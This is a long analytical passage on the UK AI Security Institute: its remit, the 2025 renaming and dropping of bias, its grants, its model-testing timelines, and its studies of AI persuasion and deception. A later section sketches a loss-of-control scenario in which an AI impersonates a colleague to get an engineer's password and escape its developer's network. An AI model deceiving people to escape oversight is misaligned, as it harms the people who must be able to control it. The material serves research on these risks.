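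AISI and the Ada Lovelace Institute disagreed about how a government should use its best testers. AISI prioritised the most serious risks and preferred neglected subjects that suit a government body. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted AISI to spend more effort on products in ordinary use, including some that do not contain a frontier model.

How informative a model test is depends largely on the harm. If a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, that ability is alarming in almost any product, so testing the model is very informative. Context still matters a little, because the product may include extra filters. Whether a chatbot gives benefit claimants poor advice or makes lonely people lonelier depends almost entirely on the product, the user and the rest of the user's life. AISI's methods were reasonable for the risks it ranked highest but a poor fit for the societal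 impacts on its own list, and the criticism seems right about those impacts.

The two sides disagreed less about legal powers than it first appears. Ilott and Leung welcomed the government's plan to give AISI a basis in law, which they thought critical to its "power and independence". They also hoped that test results would help governments decide whether and how to intervene, but they did not ask for AISI itself to be able to block a release. Ministers have moved more slowly than either side wanted. Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted that AISI still relied on the companies' goodwill two years later.

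### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

AISI's most practical response to the problem of context was to fund outside research on it. Hogarth wrote in May 2024 that testing what models could do was not enough, and that "we also need to ask whether society is resilient". The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced a grants programme at the Seoul summit that week.

In this programme, "systemic" refers to the systems that a society depends on, such as hospitals, financial markets and transport. A researcher on one of these grants might start with a hospital and ask what could go wrong there once doctors and managers rely on AI, whereas a capability tester starts with a model and asks what it can do. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risks" differently, for risks that developers must look for in their general-purpose models, so research on "systemic" AI safety can mean quite different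 things in the UK and the EU.

AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that universities, businesses and non-profits submitted over 300 grant applications, which more than 150 outside reviewers cut to 82. A panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, assessed the shortlist, and AISI chose the final 20. AISI had become the AI Security Institute by the time it announced them. Each project received up to £200,000, so the round cost at most £4 million of the £15 million or more that AISI now reports for outside research.

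Some of the projects were close to what the Ada Lovelace Institute had asked for. One grant went to the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and a partner called Emlyn Square for SAFEHAZ, a project on AI in high-hazard environments. An ordinary test could show that a model misreads 1 instrument in 500. An inspector would also need to know whether an operator at a chemical plant would notice the mistake, and whether years of relying on the AI had left the operator less able to run the plant without it. Another grant, to a company called Newton's Tree, funded work on how to introduce and oversee language models in clinical care.

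Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham received a grant to develop ways to investigate and learn from AI safety incidents. In aviation, investigators examine near misses as well as crashes, look for causes in training and procedures as well as in the machine, and share the lessons so that other airlines can avoid the same problem. AI needs something similar because so many organisations use the same few models. If an AI assistant at one hospital sometimes leaves allergies out of discharge letters, every other hospital using it should hear about it. The founding paper had suggested collecting reports of harm from systems in use, without committing AISI to do so. A good method of investigation would make such reports more useful, but someone would still have to collect them and persuade people to submit them.

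A third project, PRIV-LOC, brought together researchers from Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology to study a threat to privacy. Some AI models can use details such as road markings, plants and building styles to work out where a photograph was taken. Someone who removes the location data from a holiday picture may still reveal where they are, and a stalker no longer needs any skill to find out. A developer could train its model to refuse such requests, but that would also hinder journalists trying to verify photographs from a war. The researchers therefore planned to look for what AISI called "sociotechnical solutions", which involve people's habits and the rules of online platforms as well as the model. A separate project at Glasgow and Edinburgh examined the risks of AI in wearable devices.

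Privacy was not part of the definition of societal impacts in the February 2024 plan, so these two grants funded outside researchers to study a subject that AISI's own team had apparently set aside. The same may be true of work, where AISI funded projects on how automation affects operators' skills, on training union members to recognise the risks of AI, and on how local councils adopt it. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute studied how AI-generated disinformation could worsen public disorder during a security incident, when people want news urgently and the police have confirmed little.

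Some projects were not societal in the sense used here. One at Imperial College London was about running AI models without exposing confidential data, and one at Oxford was about how an AI system should choose when neither of two options is clearly better. Several dealt with AI agents that compete or cooperate with one another, a subject AISI took up in its own research agenda in 2025.

The grants let AISI fund work on many topics at low cost, but they were small and short. AISI expected findings over the following 12 months, which was enough time to interview hospital staff or build a tool, but not to find out whether operators lose their skills over several years. The programme was separate from the testing of new models, so a researcher who discovered a problem in a hospital had no formal way to get a question about it into AISI's next test.

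None of the 20 project titles mentions bias or discrimination. Some of the work on public services or healthcare may well have touched on these issues, but AISI did not make them a theme of the programme.

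## February 2025: the UK institute is renamed and drops bias from its remit

On 14 February 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. His department wrote in a press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

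In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had defined AI security as protecting AI systems themselves from attack or theft, such as criminals stealing a company's model. Kyle used "security" to mean protecting the public from what AI systems can do, so the term now also covered criminals using the model to impersonate somebody's bank.

The new meaning included loss of control. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said AISI's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic". He also told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country. He said the government would share the results with its allies but could not discuss them in public.

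### A team for criminal misuse

The main practical change was a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on subjects including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Kyle told the conference that reports of such material found online by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had quadrupled in a year. He also described how criminals stole $25 million by imitating bank officials in a live video call.

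AISI had already consulted the Home Office for its 2024 test of Claude's safeguards, but the new team planned to do much more. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* explains that its staff begin by working out the stages of a crime at which AI could help most. In an impersonation scam, for example, a criminal has to find a victim, imitate someone the victim trusts, keep the conversation going and move the money. AI might make the imitation far easier without making the proceeds any easier to launder.

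The team then tests models on those stages, using images, sound and video as well as text. Specialists play the part of criminals, and researchers search anonymised records of AI use for signs of misuse. The team also planned to test consumer products built on AI models, such as image-editing apps. The founding paper had suggested usage data for studying societal impacts, and the Ada Lovelace Institute had urged AISI to test products, so AISI was adopting methods that suited societal research but using them to study crime. AISI was still advertising for someone to lead the work when it published this account.

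### Kyle's reasons

On 24 February Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He wrote that the change brought AISI into line with what the public expected of such an institute, but cited no survey. He also wrote that AISI should concentrate on the most serious risks and that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes.

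The argument about serious risks is the strongest of these. Kyle pointed to a clear rise over 18 months in the AI capabilities that matter most to national security. In Munich he had also said that models first reached PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions in 2024, and that AISI could get round the safeguards of every model it had tested. Testing for such dangers can require secret knowledge, as the founding paper had argued, whereas any university can test a public chatbot for bias.

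But universities have to wait until a chatbot is public, while AISI often sees models earlier, when the developer can still fix them. Early access is as useful for finding bias as for finding dangerous knowledge. Simple tests for bias are also quick to run. AISI had prepared its career advice test for a ten-minute demonstration, so repeating it on each new model would have taken little time away from research on weapons.

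Kyle gave another reason in Munich that he left out of the letter. He said AISI's staff "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" because they are scientists and not politicians. Defining bias can be a political choice. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women have the required qualification. A model that shortlists everyone who is qualified will choose more men. A model that shortlists 50 of each will include at least ten unqualified women and leave out at least ten qualified men. People can agree on all these facts and still disagree about which model is fairer.

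However, scientists can measure a difference without deciding whether it is unjust. AISI's career test showed how much a model's advice changed when only the parents' jobs changed, and ministers could have decided whether that mattered. AISI treats hacking similarly, measuring what a model can do and leaving the release decision to others.

The government's wording also varied. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament on the day of the letter, Kyle (2025) wrote that the team's work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. This suggests that the institute had never given these subjects much attention, whereas the press release reads like a decision to stop working on them. Neither wording strictly forbids AISI from testing for bias, but a researcher there would now find such a test hard to justify.

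### What became of the other programmes

David Meyer of Fortune asked the government who would now monitor bias, but had received no reply by the time he published *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025). Kyle answered the question in his letter ten days later, naming the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant programme for reducing bias and discrimination in AI systems, and the department's work on AI assurance, which covers ways of checking that AI systems are safe and reliable.

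According to the UK government's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), the Challenge had provided just over £465,000 for four projects since 2023, which is about 0.7% of AISI's current annual funding. It ended in March 2025, the month after Kyle's letter. The government published the findings that December without naming a successor.

The projects were useful. In one of them, Coefficient Systems, a British company, tested nine language models as recruiters. For each of four jobs, it wrote eight CVs that differed only in the candidate's name, then asked each model to rank the candidates 200 times. If names made no difference, each CV would come first about 25 times. But the models showed racial and gender bias, and its direction depended on the job. One model tended to prefer women and black candidates for a human resources post, and men and Asian candidates for a software engineering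 post.

An overall average could hide this pattern. If women came first 60% of the time for one job and 40% for the other, they would come first half the time overall, and the model would look fair.

Researchers at King's College London studied a model that predicts cardiac arrest in hospital patients. Using more than 10,000 patient records, they found it performed worse for people with short medical histories, including younger patients and emergency admissions. The training data also reflected gender disparities in how hospitals identify cardiac arrest. The team redesigned the model to perform consistently on short records and added clinical guidelines to counter the historical bias. Clinicians then agreed with the model in about 90% of test cases.

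The Open University found varying levels of gender and disability bias in a system that alerts tutors to students who may need help. The Alan Turing Institute tested FinBERT, a model that classifies financial news as positive or negative, and found no significant gap between texts about richer and poorer parts of the world. But the model performed inconsistently on real news, and adding a large number to a text could change its classification. The government nevertheless concluded that all four projects had found some bias.

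These results support part of Kyle's case. Finding out why an alarm fails some hospital patients requires medical records and clinicians, and AISI is not an obvious place for that work. But the government also wrote that bias in such a system could have life-threatening consequences, so it is hard to exclude bias as a whole from the "serious" risks. A competition for four grants also could not check each new frontier model.

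AI assurance is a much broader programme than the Challenge, so it does not guarantee that anyone checks for bias. A hospital could buy a thorough assessment of an AI system's accuracy and data security without learning whether it works equally well for women and men. Discrimination by an AI system can still be illegal, even though AISI does not look for it. The two regulators that supported the Challenge, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office, both said they would continue working on AI.

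The department that Kyle had made responsible for bias no longer exists. The new government decided in July 2026 to disband it, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. Members of the Lords asked what would happen to science and technology funding while its successor was being set up. Lionel Tarassenko, one of the members, warned that the reorganisation would take 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI".

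### The critics

Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, made the main case against the change in a statement that Mark Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes at length. Birtwistle accepted that governments must deal with national security and welcomed quick action on crime. But he objected that the government had promised to tackle a range of harms through AISI and was now abandoning that promise without a clear plan for anyone else to take over. The harms he named included bias and AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

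Birtwistle also had a good answer to the claim that bias was less serious. He pointed out that the International AI Safety Report, a review of research led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats harms from bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as well established. Kyle had relied on the same report in both his speech and his letter to argue that AI models might themselves become dangerous, though he wrote that nobody yet knew the full extent of that risk. The risk could still be much larger and deserve priority, but Kyle did not explain why AISI should stop looking at harms that were already happening.

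Birtwistle also thought the change could damage the government's plans for growth. He cited scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that ignoring such risks could turn the public against the technology, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle had argued in Munich that businesses will use AI only if they trust it. If so, employers have reason to worry about recruitment tools that illegally reject women, as well as tools that hackers can break into.

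Birtwistle said the narrower focus was out of step with what the public wanted, while Kyle said it was what most people would expect. Birtwistle's evidence was that the public does not want AI adopted without assurance of its safety. That seems plausible, but it does not show whether people want AISI to provide the assurance.

Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. He was particularly worried about the data companies use to train their models. If the government ignored this data, he argued, large internet platforms would make decisions about it without public debate.

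Heidy Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, was concerned about military use. AISI was to work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, while AI companies were offering their models for defence. Khlaaf argued that such models have security weaknesses and that an enemy might extract sensitive information from their training data. She welcomed the prospect of AISI investigating this, but feared that superficial tests would make the systems look ready when they were not. She wanted evaluation to be insulated from partnerships with industry, which is difficult for AISI because it needs the companies' permission to test their unreleased models.

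Ayesha Bhatti criticized AISI's focus on a narrow set of risks, but unlike some other critics, she wanted it to promote AI adoption instead of returning to bias or covering other risks. Her *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (Center for Data Innovation, 2025) argued that the government should have turned it into an "AI Solutions Institute" that spread good practice in using AI.

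### Whether the work changed

Kyle said that AISI's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, said in the press release that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". Kyle's claim is easier to defend than Hogarth's.

Hogarth's claim doesn't fit the record. Security had probably received the most attention from the beginning, but it had never been AISI's whole remit. Hogarth himself had announced a research director for societal impacts in February 2024, and that November AISI still listed "the impacts on society" among the matters that would concern it most. Meyer also noted that AISI had invited grant applications on AI that manipulates public opinion, and on AI that reinforces bias in transport or the emergency services.

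Kyle's claim is closer to the truth because AISI was already publishing little on bias. It had left bias out of its definition of societal impacts a year earlier and had not made it a theme of its grants. In February 2025 the government cancelled a commitment that AISI had mostly stopped acting on. The cancellation still mattered because critics could no longer point to the founding paper and ask when the work would resume.

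### What is known about the motive

The government linked the change to economic growth. It put growth in the title of the press release, and Kyle described the renaming as part of "helping us to unleash AI and grow the economy". He reasoned that people would adopt AI faster if they thought it was secure. A month earlier, the government had published a plan to spread AI through the economy and public services.

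Commentators suspected that the UK government also wanted to please Washington. Donald Trump had returned to the presidency in January and quickly cancelled Joe Biden's order on AI, which included protections for civil liberties. At the Paris AI summit, in the same week as Kyle's speech, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not "AI safety". The United States and the UK then refused to sign the summit's declaration. Meyer concluded that the renaming appeared to be part of a British strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* similarly concluded that Britain would pursue innovation with less regulation.

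Any strategy behind these documented events is an inference. Britain said it refused to sign the Paris declaration because the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security. That explanation is at least consistent with what Kyle said in Munich. In his speech, letter and written statement, he does not present the renaming as a response to American policy.

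The timing also shows that Trump's return cannot explain why AISI stopped studying bias. AISI had begun to neglect bias in 2024, while Biden was president, and the American institute did not drop "safety" from its own name until June 2025, after the British one had. Trump's return might explain why ministers chose that week to announce that AISI had stopped.

The mention of freedom of speech is harder to explain on security grounds. The founding paper did not list it as a subject for testing, so the government was ruling out work AISI had not planned. Ministers may have wanted to reassure American officials who suspected safety institutes of censorship, or to keep AISI out of British arguments about who decides what counts as disinformation.

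The government announced an agreement with Anthropic alongside the renaming, but the agreement is weaker evidence of motive than its timing suggests. Kyle and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed it the day before. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is voluntary and not legally binding. It covers public services, science and start-ups, and commits both sides to continue AISI's research with the company. It does not mention bias or any change to AISI's remit. The government made a similar agreement that July, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), so the Anthropic agreement looks like part of a general policy of working with AI companies.

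The agreement is relevant to Khlaaf's point about independence because one department was now responsible for both testing Anthropic's models and finding uses for them. Anthropic reports that the department later chose it to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. The assistant would at first help people find jobs and training, which is similar to the career advice that AISI had tested for class bias. By the time the government chose Anthropic, AISI's job no longer included checking whether such an assistant treats people equally, though this one may well do so.

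### The old list and the new remit

The announcement excluded bias and discrimination but did not make clear whether the other harms on the founding list were still in the remit. AISI's research agenda, published in May, made this clearer. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* lists criminal misuse, societal resilience and human influence among the institute's areas of work. The table shows how the February announcement and the agenda treat each societal harm in the 2023 founding paper.

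| Founding list, 2023 | Announcement, February 2025 | Result by May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biased outputs and reasoning | Excluded | Dropped |
| Systemic discrimination | Excluded | Dropped |
| Privacy harms | Not mentioned | Dropped as a subject of its own |
| Psychological impacts | Not mentioned | Kept, mainly as emotional dependence |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Not mentioned | Kept as human influence |
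| Impacts on democracy | Mentioned as a target for hostile people | Kept, partly under a security label |
| Trust in institutions | Institutions mentioned as a target for hostile people | Kept, partly under a security label |

Crime was not on this list in 2023. The founding paper did not mention fraud and put "cyber-criminality" under misuse. Both subjects were now part of AISI's security work, and AISI had a dedicated criminal misuse team.

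The security label can change what researchers look for. Kyle spoke of protecting citizens from people who would use AI against Britain's institutions and democratic values. That description clearly covers a foreign government that uses chatbots to spread lies before an election. It less clearly covers a popular chatbot that gets the parties' policies wrong by accident and misleads voters who rely on it. Kyle's account of loss of control allowed for security risks without a human enemy, but he did not apply the same reasoning to accidental harm to democracy.

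AISI's research stayed broader than the announcement suggested. AISI later reported early signs of "broader societal impacts", including growing use of AI to research political issues. In July 2025 the junior minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, told Parliament that AISI studied the risks of advanced AI and their potential impacts, without limiting these to security. In February, in an article first published the evening before Kyle spoke, Meyer had written that AISI was no longer watching societal risks and no longer appeared to focus on AI escaping control. He was right about bias but wrong about both broader claims.

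Privacy was also dropped from the list but received much less attention than bias. Kyle's letter did not mention it, though AISI's grants still supported some outside research on privacy.

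## 2025: two new teams and how their work meets model testing

On 6 May 2025, less than three months after the renaming, AISI published a research agenda on six kinds of risk. The first four were cyber misuse, criminal misuse, autonomous systems and dual-use science (scientific skill that could also help make a weapon). The other two, societal resilience and human influence, covered what remained of the old societal impacts programme.

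The AI Security Institute described Societal Resilience as a new activity for 2025. This team tracks how businesses, organisations and individuals use AI, with a focus on sectors where people may encounter it without any control or consent. For example, a hospital might use AI to decide which patients see a specialist first. The team planned to combine usage data with interviews, case studies and field observation.

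The Human Influence team was new mainly in name, since AISI credited it with the survey on human-like chatbots from September 2024, when the institute still had a single societal impacts team. It mostly runs laboratory studies with volunteers on three risks: deliberate attempts to persuade or deceive people, emotional bonds with chatbots, and influence too subtle for people to notice, such as an assistant quietly steering users towards a sponsor's products.

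AISI's examples of the most serious emerging risks came from four of the six subjects: hacking, chemical and biological risks, crime and autonomous systems. They included neither of the societal subjects, Societal Resilience and Human Influence. AISI described testing models before release for hacking, crime and autonomy. Although societal research now had a second team, AISI mentioned no such tests for either societal subject. As recently as October 2024, it had listed societal impacts among the priorities for its evaluations.

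### How AISI chooses risks

AISI said it considers three factors when choosing what to study: how severe and widespread the harm could be, or whether it threatens national security; whether the most advanced AI makes the risk much worse; and whether a government-backed research body is the right one to deliver the remedy. It did not call these strict conditions, so a risk can presumably be weak on one factor and still qualify.

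AISI worded the first factor in two ways. In one passage, it gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm "or" threaten national security, and in another it uses "and" instead. This may be careless drafting, but a lot of societal research depends on which wording applies. If 20 million people used a companion chatbot and 1 in 5,000 became so attached to it that they dropped out of work or school, 4,000 people across the country would have a serious problem, but national security would not be threatened. Emotional dependence would therefore qualify only under the "or" wording.

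Hacking fits the second factor well, because more capable models can break into better-defended systems. Emotional dependence fits it less clearly, because a more capable model may hold a more convincing conversation, but its warmth is largely a design choice. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about her AISI team's research, Gausen (2025) reported that people became most attached to chatbots that were moderately eager to form a relationship. Job losses fit the factor better, since a model that can do more tasks can replace more workers. Biased advice fits it badly. Adamczyk and colleagues found very little class bias in GPT-5.2, so bias does not necessarily grow with capability.

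The third factor also gives mixed results. The main remedy for emotional dependence is for companies to redesign their chatbots, which AISI cannot make them do. But a company that profits from long conversations has little reason to look for the harm, and AISI can take its findings straight to ministers and developers. For job losses, the government, not a research body, is responsible for remedies such as retraining and benefits.

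AISI also continued to prefer neglected subjects. techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) described AISI's focus as research that industry and academia cannot or do not do. This focus favours large trials that few universities can afford over simple tests for bias.

These factors allow AISI to study at least some societal harms but don't require it to. AISI did not publish a rating of each subject against the factors. Ministers could therefore close either team without changing the criteria.

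### Eight days with a new model

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of published disclosures that miclchen made largely with AI, lists 13 November as the day AISI started testing and says it had eight days to test the model. AISI tested a pre-release version in simulated scenarios to see whether it would misbehave given the opportunity. Anthropic included a section on AISI's work among the alignment and sabotage tests in the document it published about the model.

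Before AISI receives a model, it designs the tests, plans the analysis and drafts the report, including the kind of headline claims it expects to make. This preparation lets it complete automated tests, including checking and reporting, in one to two weeks.

If the Human Influence team had wanted to use the same eight days to test whether Opus 4.5 changes people's opinions about a policy, it would have needed ethical approval first. Studies of deception need particular care, because the researchers mislead people who have agreed to help them. *Who are you?* (2026), an experiment in which an AI imitated a particular person in a chat, needed a separate ethics protocol to hide the AI's presence until the end.

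Ethics also limits what a study can measure. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers cannot justify causing real harm in an experiment, so they look for small changes in belief and behaviour that might indicate a larger danger. Their experiments at Google DeepMind ended with a video explaining the study and a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood it.

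The team would then have to recruit enough people. Suppose volunteers rate the policy from 0 to 100, their ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the team wants to detect an average shift of 3 points. By the usual standards, the study should have an 80% chance of detecting that shift if it is real, and only a 5% chance of reporting a shift if there is none. The number of people required in each group is:

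n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 3² ≈ 1,090

On the normal curve, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-positive rate and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detecting a real shift. With two groups, the study needs about 2,180 people. With only 500 in each group, it would miss a real 3-point shift about half the time.

The formula divides by the square of the shift, so small effects require very large studies. Testers often want to know whether a new model is more persuasive than the previous one, and that difference may be only a point. Researchers can need fewer participants if they ask for opinions before the conversation as well as after it. If the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first set cuts the required number by 64%.

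| Shift to detect | People per group, final rating only | People per group, adjusted for first rating |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 390 | 140 |
| 3 points | 1,090 | 390 |
| 1 point | 9,800 | 3,500 |

Websites that recruit paid participants could probably supply 2,000 people within days, so recruitment alone would not rule out the study. Getting a model that stays the same throughout is harder. Apollo Research, another outside tester, received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, miclchen notes. Testers who use automated tests can rerun them on the new version, but researchers who study human participants would have to recruit more people or combine answers from people who had talked to different versions.

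AISI's secrecy rules are another difficulty. The institute gives each main company and each pre-release test a code name, and restricts information to staff who need it. Showing an unreleased model to 2,000 people outside the institute would be hard to reconcile with those rules, and the developer would have to agree.

If approval and materials were already in place, a study of single conversations might just fit into eight days. It would be very difficult in the three working days that AISI had for Opus 4.6, and impossible for Mythos 5.1, because AISI reportedly had no early access to that model (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

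A study of emotional dependence could not fit into any of these periods. Gausen's team followed people for a month to see how relationships with chatbots affected them. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is a suitable minimum for most evaluations of systemic risk, but even that would leave almost no time to analyse a month-long trial.

### Can an automated test replace the volunteers?

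The deadline would matter much less if AISI could predict a model's effect on people from its answers alone. An automated test could count how often a model uses manipulative tactics, meaning attempts to bypass a person's reasoning, and testers could treat a high count as a warning.

To check whether this works, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their views on a question of public policy, finance or health. Some then discussed it with a model that had a hidden goal, while others read cards that favoured one side. Everyone rated their views again and decided whether to take actions such as committing money. The researchers also counted the model's manipulative tactics. Higher counts did not consistently go with larger changes in people's beliefs or behaviour.

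The results also varied between subjects and countries. Testers might therefore learn little about health advice in India from a British study of political persuasion, and they would need about nine studies to cover three subjects in three countries. The count of tactics is still useful, because Akbulut and colleagues consider manipulation harmful in itself, even when it fails. A developer might want to reduce manipulation for that reason alone.

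Testers can study other societal questions without recruiting volunteers for each new model, because the problem is visible in the model's answers. In June 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *Blog*, the Human Influence team released RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked. The team based the test on how real users ask this question, and testers can run it on a new model as quickly as a hacking test.

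AISI had suggested a similar division of labour in 2024. Researchers would use human studies to establish how much capability is worrying, then use automated tests to monitor models for it. This is sensible when the automated score tracks the effect on people, and the findings on manipulation show that researchers have to check whether it does for each harm.

### Human studies and release decisions

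At least one participant study has informed a model release, but at a company rather than a government institute. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 610 people, in which 421 were assigned to a chatbot instructed to persuade them and 189 read flashcards. The company compared how far the two groups changed their opinions and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a cause.

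On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than the flashcards did. It used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google DeepMind found no significant difference in how much the two models influenced people. From an automated test alone, the new model would have seemed more dangerous. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its thresholds for harmful manipulation, weapons, hacking or other severe risks, and judged it acceptable to release.

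The experiment was fairly small. With groups of 421 and 189 and a standard deviation of 25 points, it could reliably detect a difference of about 6 points, or about 4 after adjusting for first ratings. That may be enough for a threshold of "substantial" changes in belief, but the experiment could have missed a smaller increase in persuasiveness. The study also supported a decision to release the model, so it does not show whether the company would have delayed a launch after a bad result.

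Google DeepMind had a large advantage over AISI because it could test several versions of its own model during development. For biological risks, it also considered early results from an outside trial in which novices did laboratory work with help from AI models, including the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using evidence from an older model resembles the proxy testing that AISI considered in 2024.

No AISI participant study is publicly known to have affected a model release. AISI's 2026 blog posts about individual new models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, concern hacking or unauthorised attacks. AISI may have privately shared results from its human studies with developers, since its agenda included telling them how well AI can persuade and deceive.

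### A guessing game and loss of control

AISI's societal research comes closest to model testing in its deception game, in which a detective questions a player who may be lying about their gender. AISI built a chatbot that can play either role, so researchers can compare how well people and AI lie and detect lies. The secret is low-stakes, which lets them study deception without putting the players at risk.

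Gausen reported that AISI had studied 16,000 people in games of this kind by December 2025. Players had an incentive to withhold information if they were talking to an AI, but the AI systems were still better than humans at extracting it. Gausen called this ability superhuman but gave no scores in the talk, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

AISI calls the behaviours in the game "a critical link in the risk chain for loss of control". For example, an AI system that found no technical way to copy itself out of its developer's network could pose as a colleague and persuade an engineer to give it a password. Whether it got out would then depend on the engineer's judgement.

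The game tests only part of that chain. Players are volunteers guarding a trivial secret from a stranger, while an engineer who gets a message from a supposed colleague knows the security rules and can phone that colleague to check. But engineers may also trust such a message more than players trust an opponent. An AI's good score in the game is a reason to test it in the engineer's situation, but does not show how often it would succeed there.

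AISI also planned to use the Human Influence team's expertise to understand cyber-attacks in which criminals trick people into helping them. Small effects matter a great deal in these attacks because the attacker may need only one password. If an AI writes to 1,000 employees and persuades 1% of them to reveal a password, the attacker has ten. Testing only the model's programming skills would miss this risk.

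These links probably make societal research more secure. If ministers narrowed AISI's remit again, the institute could defend its deception studies as part of its work on loss of control. The same study can also serve both purposes. AISI wanted to learn from the game whether AI can deceive some groups more easily than others. The answer matters to a bank protecting its customers and to a company protecting its models.

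But a security purpose can also narrow what researchers study. They need to know how much information a capable model can extract, at most, from a wary adult to protect an AI company. Protecting ordinary users also requires studying people who like and trust a chatbot, including teenagers and lonely people, over several months. The remedies differ too, since stricter password rules would protect the company but not a teenager who trusts a chatbot.

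AISI's agenda contains a hint of this narrowing. It describes emotional bonds with chatbots as a risk because they leave people vulnerable to manipulation. That reasoning doesn't cover the harm to someone who gives up his friends for a chatbot that never manipulates him. But AISI also planned to study whether advice on health, relationships and careers improves or damages people's wellbeing, which has no obvious security purpose. Gausen's team then measured the lasting effects of chatbot relationships, so security had not displaced AISI's other work by the end of 2025.

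The Societal Resilience team has weaker links to model testing. Its findings go mainly to policymakers, and it has no test of its own that could prompt a developer to change a model before release. Some of the risks it tracks, such as failures in critical infrastructure, fit easily into a security remit, but job losses and overreliance are harder to justify as security concerns.

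## 2024 to 2026: experiments on how AI influences people

AISI's Human Influence team studies what AI models can get people to do, whereas most AI safety research focuses on model capabilities. The team's review, *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (7 December 2026), reports dozens of studies over two years with more than 80,000 participants. Well over half of the participants took part in experiments on political persuasion, so the evidence on that topic is much stronger than the evidence on companionship or flattery.

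The team's September 2024 survey asked whether people want AI to be more human-like. The answers could help a company decide whether its chatbot should have a first name or talk about its feelings. But a survey of preferences can't show how such a chatbot affects its users, since someone may like a warm chatbot and be worse off for using it.

In September 2025 AISI reported on a large study of people who look for political information with AI. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues later published it in *PNAS Nexus* as *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, a title that states the main finding. Search is a sensible comparison because most voters would use it if they had no chatbot. The result is reassuring about ordinary use, though an average gain in knowledge could hide errors on particular questions. It also doesn't show what happens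 when somebody instructs the chatbot to take a side.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* on 4 December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues examined whether chatbots will become more persuasive simply because developers build larger ones, or whether it depends more on how people train and instruct them. They told 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 British political issues. If size were decisive, the advantage would go to the few organisations that can afford the largest models, but a small group with a free model on a laptop could also have it if training mattered most.

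Adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model for up to ten turns. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Those who chatted could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

Hackenburg and colleagues report 76,977 participants across three experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, puts the total at more than 42,000. The larger figure may count some people more than once, because adding it to the participants in the team's 2026 persuasion experiments and the 16,000 players of its deception game gives about 100,000 people, well above the total in AISI's review.

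The effect of model size was hard to isolate because companies also train their larger models differently. The researchers therefore took open models, which anyone can download and modify, and trained them all for conversation on the same 100,000 example dialogues. Any remaining differences between the models should then come mostly from their scale, measured by the computing power used in their original training.

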